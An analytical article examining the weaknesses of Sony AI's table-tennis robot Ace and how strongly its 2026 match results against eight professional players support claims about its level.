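In Sony AI's April article, Dürr lists Ace's weaknesses, which mostly concern its shots. For example, Ace tends to hit the ball too soon after the bounce. Dürr expects its timing to become more human as exploration, the part of training in which the policy tries unfamiliar actions, improves.

Always hitting early is different from the early movement that Hirano admired. Getting into position early gives a player more choice about when to hit, and always hitting early gives up some of that choice. Hitting early does leave the opponent less time to recover, and it may have contributed to Hirano's impression that the robot was very fast. But Ace seldom stands further back, where a player has more time to deal with a hard shot.

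Dürr also mentions that the simulator was inaccurate for very hard smashes. This error mattered more as Ace used more power. It may be one reason Ace did not win its points in April 2025 with harder shots, although Sony AI does not make that connection and the robot also had weaker motors then.

Ace's limited ability to adapt to an opponent may be harder to fix. Sony AI says on its project page that the robot continually updates its "strike trajectory and strategy" from the ball's flight and spin. This lets Ace adapt to each ball, but adapting to an opponent means remembering what has worked against them and changing the plan. Stone said that both tactics and strategy needed improvement, using "strategy" to mean planning over a whole match.

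Ace kept losing points after returning Takenaka's knuckle serve. A person would probably have tried a different return. Ace might happen to choose a better one, but Sony AI describes no way for it to learn during a match that its usual return is failing, while a human opponent can look for weaknesses in Ace's play as the match goes on. Between matches, the team can retrain the policy or remove serves that lose points, as it did before some of the 2026 matches.

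## What the results say about Ace's level

In its June post, Sony AI writes that Ace is "capable of consistently outperforming professional players" under official competition rules. Ace lost both its matches against professionals in April 2025 and beat one of two professionals in December, so the claim is based almost entirely on the 24 matches of 2026. Ace won 17 of those matches, 37 of the 53 games and 525 of the 892 points.

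| 2026 matches | Matches won by Ace | Share | 95% range | Games won | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 of 24 | 71% | 51–85% | 37 of 53 | 59% |
| Against women | 13 of 14 | 93% | 69–99% | 27 of 31 | 64% |
| Against men | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | 10 of 22 | 52% |
| With external umpires | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% | 16 of 23 | 60% |
| Without external umpires | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% | 21 of 30 | 58% |

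(The ranges are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate uncertainty in a percentage. They treat every match as independent.)

The ranges account for luck. A robot with anywhere from a 51% to an 85% chance of winning each match could plausibly have won 17 of 24.

### Eight opponents, not 24

These ranges are too narrow because the 24 matches were not independent. Ace played each professional between two and six times, and matches between the same two opponents tend to have the same winner. Daito Ono won all three of his matches, while Takako Nagao, Shunsuke Okano, Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano lost all of theirs. Ono's second and third wins are evidence of how Ace does against him, but weaker evidence of how it does against professionals in general.

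A more cautious calculation counts each player once. Ace won 100% of its matches against four of the players, and 83%, 50%, 33% and 0% against the other four. The average is again 71%, but the 95% range now runs from about 39% to 100%. The 24 matches provide roughly as much information as a dozen independent ones, so it is still possible that Ace would lose most of its matches against a wider group of professionals.

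Even this calculation assumes that the eight players were typical. They volunteered, according to Sony AI, so they were not a random sample. The Sony team counts nine professionals in its paper on the robot's hardware, so there may also have been a ninth player. If a ninth player had won every match, the average would fall to 63%.

"Consistently" is therefore too strong a word for Ace's results against professionals as a whole. Ace won most of its matches against five of the eight, split two with Fumiya Igarashi, and lost most of its matches against Ono and Tonin Ryuzaki. It does fit Ace's results against women, since Ace won most of its matches against each of the four.

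### Women and men

The difference between Ace's results against women and men looks very large, but it comes from only eight players. If all 24 matches were independent and the opponent's sex made no difference, Ace's 17 wins would include at least 13 against women less than 1% of the time. Counting players instead of matches gives weaker evidence of a difference. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight players, and in five of them (7%), Ace's average win rate against the chosen four is at least as high as it was against the women.

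The difference is probably real, especially since Hirano expected Ace to struggle with men's serves and power. But one more man who played like Okano, or one woman who played like Ono, would have made the difference much smaller.

Ace scored more points than the men, 196 to 178, but lost six of the ten matches. Its lead in points came from the matches against Okano, whom it outscored 44-13, but that large margin gave it only two wins. Against the other three men, Ace scored 152 points to their 165 and won two of eight matches.

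### What a best-of-three match can show

A slightly better player often loses a short match. The standard way to calculate how often is to treat every point as independent, with the same chance of success each time. Dominicy, Ley and Swan (2011), in *A Stochastic Analysis of Table Tennis*, derive the probability of each score in this way. If a player wins each point with probability p, the chance of winning a game 11-k is

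C(10+k, 10) × p¹¹ × (1 − p)ᵏ

where C(10+k, 10) is the number of orders in which the points could fall. Under the golden point rule, the loser can finish with anything from 0 to 10 points, so adding up the chances for those 11 scores gives the chance of winning the game. The chance of winning a match follows from the chance of winning a game.

| Contest, with golden points | Chance of winning for a side that wins 55% of points |
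|---|---|
| One game | 68% |
| Best of three | 76% |
| Best of five | 81% |
| Best of seven | 85% |

A side with this advantage would lose almost a quarter of its best-of-three matches. A single win or loss is therefore weak evidence of whether Ace or its opponent was better, unless the score was one-sided.

*Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (Martín, Martínez and Buldú, 2026) shows that how often the better player wins depends much more on the length of the match than on how its points are grouped into games. The effect of a small advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of points played. Of the six formats the paper compares from tennis, volleyball, badminton and table tennis, best-of-five table tennis helps the better player least. A player needs to win 54.6% of the points to win 80% of such matches. In the shorter format that Ace played in 2026, the figure is about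 56%.

Short matches give the weaker side a better chance of winning. The format therefore probably helped the women against Ace, and it may have helped Ace avoid some losses to the men.

The same calculation shows why a single figure for Ace's level is misleading. A player who won 59% of points against every opponent would win about 80% of games and 89% of matches. Ace won 59% of points overall but only 70% of its games and 71% of its matches. Martín and colleagues find a similar but smaller gap for Roger Federer, who won fewer matches than expected for someone winning 54% of points. They explain that the 54% is an average over opponents of very different strength. Ace was also far better than some of its opponents and worse than others, and the extra points it won in easy matches did not help it in the harder ones.

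The assumption that every point is alike can also fail within a single day, as it seems to have done in Ace's matches against Ryuzaki. Ace won 55% of the points but lost two of the three matches. It won 81% of the points in the first match and only 47% in the other two. Dominicy and colleagues did not test this assumption on real table tennis matches.

### Results that turned on one point

Four games in 2026 reached 10-10, and each could have changed the result of a match. In its second match against Maki Shiomi and its first against Igarashi, Ace needed only the golden point to win the match, but it lost the point and the match both times.

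The two golden points that Ace won mattered less. Each decided the first game of a match, and Ace won the second game both times. If Ace had lost either point and nothing else had changed, that match would only have gone to a deciding game.

Ace's overall record is fairly stable. It would have won 19 of its 24 matches if it had won all four golden points, and 15 if it had lost all four and then both deciders. Its 1-1 record against Igarashi is not stable, because one point in the match Ace lost could have given it both wins, and one point in the match it won could have given Igarashi both if he had also won the decider.

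### What the rankings can show

The opponents' best rankings make the field look stronger than it was, because several were years old and three of the eight players had no current ranking. Okano, Igarashi and Ono were close to their best rankings, but those were much lower than the other players'.

By current ranking, Kihara and Hirano were also much higher among women than Igarashi and Ono, who both beat Ace, were among men. Sony AI has not reported any 2026 match against a man ranked in the top 100 at the time, so the results provide no direct evidence of how Ace would do against the best men.

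Small differences in ranking mean little among lower-ranked players. *Supervised Learning for Table Tennis Match Prediction* (2023) treats rankings as mostly reliable only for top players. Its prediction model does not use the difference in rank when both players are outside the top 100. Ace's results against men fit this view, since it beat Okano easily but never beat the lower-ranked Ono.

### Hirano's estimate

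Sony AI wanted to know where Ace might rank in high-level play, but it gives no estimate of its own. It quotes Hirano, who thought the robot could reach the top ten among women and was around 50th among men. Hirano has been ranked fifth herself, so she knows what top players can do. But she had played Ace for only four games and could not test her prediction of its results against men.

Her estimate for women is plausible. Ace won all five of its matches against Hirano and Kihara, taking ten of the 11 games and 69% of the points. A player of roughly their standard would be very unlikely to beat both so heavily, so Ace was probably stronger than a woman ranked about 30th, at least against opponents who had never played it before. It is harder to say whether Ace belonged in the top ten, because none of the women it played in 2026 was then in the top 25.

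The estimate of 50th place among men looks too high. The world's 50th-ranked man would normally expect to beat men ranked 193rd, 223rd and 357th, but Ace won only three of its seven matches against them, and seven of 15 games. Ace lost all six games against Ono, which would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the two had been equally good. The scores are more consistent with a level similar to that of the men Ace played than with 50th place, though it played too few opponents to estimate its position more precisely.

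In April, Sony AI published Peter Stone's view that Ace had not yet reached the level of world champions. This is consistent with a place in the women's top ten, but it suggests that the team itself saw a gap between Ace and the very best players.

Earning a real ranking would be a harder test, because Ace would have to win longer matches at tournaments against opponents who had watched it play and prepared for it.

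### Did opponents learn to play Ace?

Ace's results got worse to some extent as its opponents gained experience, which would be expected if it had benefited from being new to all eight professionals.

Five players had at least three matches against Ace on their first day: Nagao, Shiomi, Ono, Kihara and Ryuzaki. Assuming Sony AI lists each day's matches in order, Ace won 67% of the points in their first matches, 50% in their second and 53% in their third. Ryuzaki accounts for much of the fall between the first and second matches, but the other four also won a larger share of the points in their second.

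Six of the eight players improved their share from the first match to the second, while Okano and Igarashi did worse. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least six of eight players would improve about 14% of the time, so this could be luck. Some players may also have improved because they had warmed up, which would help them against any opponent.

Ace's match results changed less than the point scores. Ace won six of eight first matches, five of eight second matches and three of five third matches. Some players learned enough to make the games closer but still lost.

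Shiomi's results are the main evidence against lasting adaptation. She won 41% of the points on 26 February but 34% when she returned almost three weeks later. However, the team had changed Ace's choice of serves for the March matches, so some of what she had learned may have been out of date. Her return therefore does not show how a prepared professional would do against an unchanged robot.

Sony AI has not published scores over time for people who have played Ace for longer, such as the coach Yamato Kawamata and the elite player Rui Takenaka. Those scores could provide better evidence of whether Ace's advantage shrinks as players get used to it.

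### How reliable is each kind of evidence?

The best-documented matches are the ones in which Ace did worst against professionals.

| Matches | Ace's results against professionals | External umpires | Peer-reviewed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lost both matches | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Beat one of two players | Apparently | No |
| 25 March and 21 April 2026 | Won 7 of 10 matches | Yes | No |
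| 17 February to 18 March 2026 | Won 10 of 14 matches | No | No |

Sony AI organized all of these matches, including those in the Nature study. Outside experts examined the methods and claims behind the April 2025 results during peer review, although the results were still not independent of the company. Nobody has reported a similar review of the later matches. In their April articles, O'Brien and Dunham both cite Sony as the source for the later wins.

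The umpired matches of 2026 are still good evidence. Sony AI names the players and umpires and gives the score of every game, so anyone who was there could contradict a false result. It also reports Ace's losses. But external umpires don't control which opponents Sony AI invites or which matches it publishes.

Sony AI says its table contains the full results against each opponent. If so, it did not pick only Ace's best matches against these eight players. But it does not explain why some of them played only two matches and others three or more. Hirano and Okano each lost two matches and did not play a third, in which they might have improved. Their schedules may be the reason. Still, fixing the number of matches in advance would have removed any suspicion that the team stopped when the results looked good.

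The matches without external umpires are the weakest evidence, because we rely on Sony AI's own account of how they were run. Even so, their results are similar to those of the umpired matches when women and men are counted separately. Ace won eight of nine matches against women without external umpires and all five with them. Against men, it won two of five matches both with and without external umpires.

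Ignoring the internal assessments would also remove all three of Ono's wins, so in that respect the stricter standard of evidence would make Ace look better.
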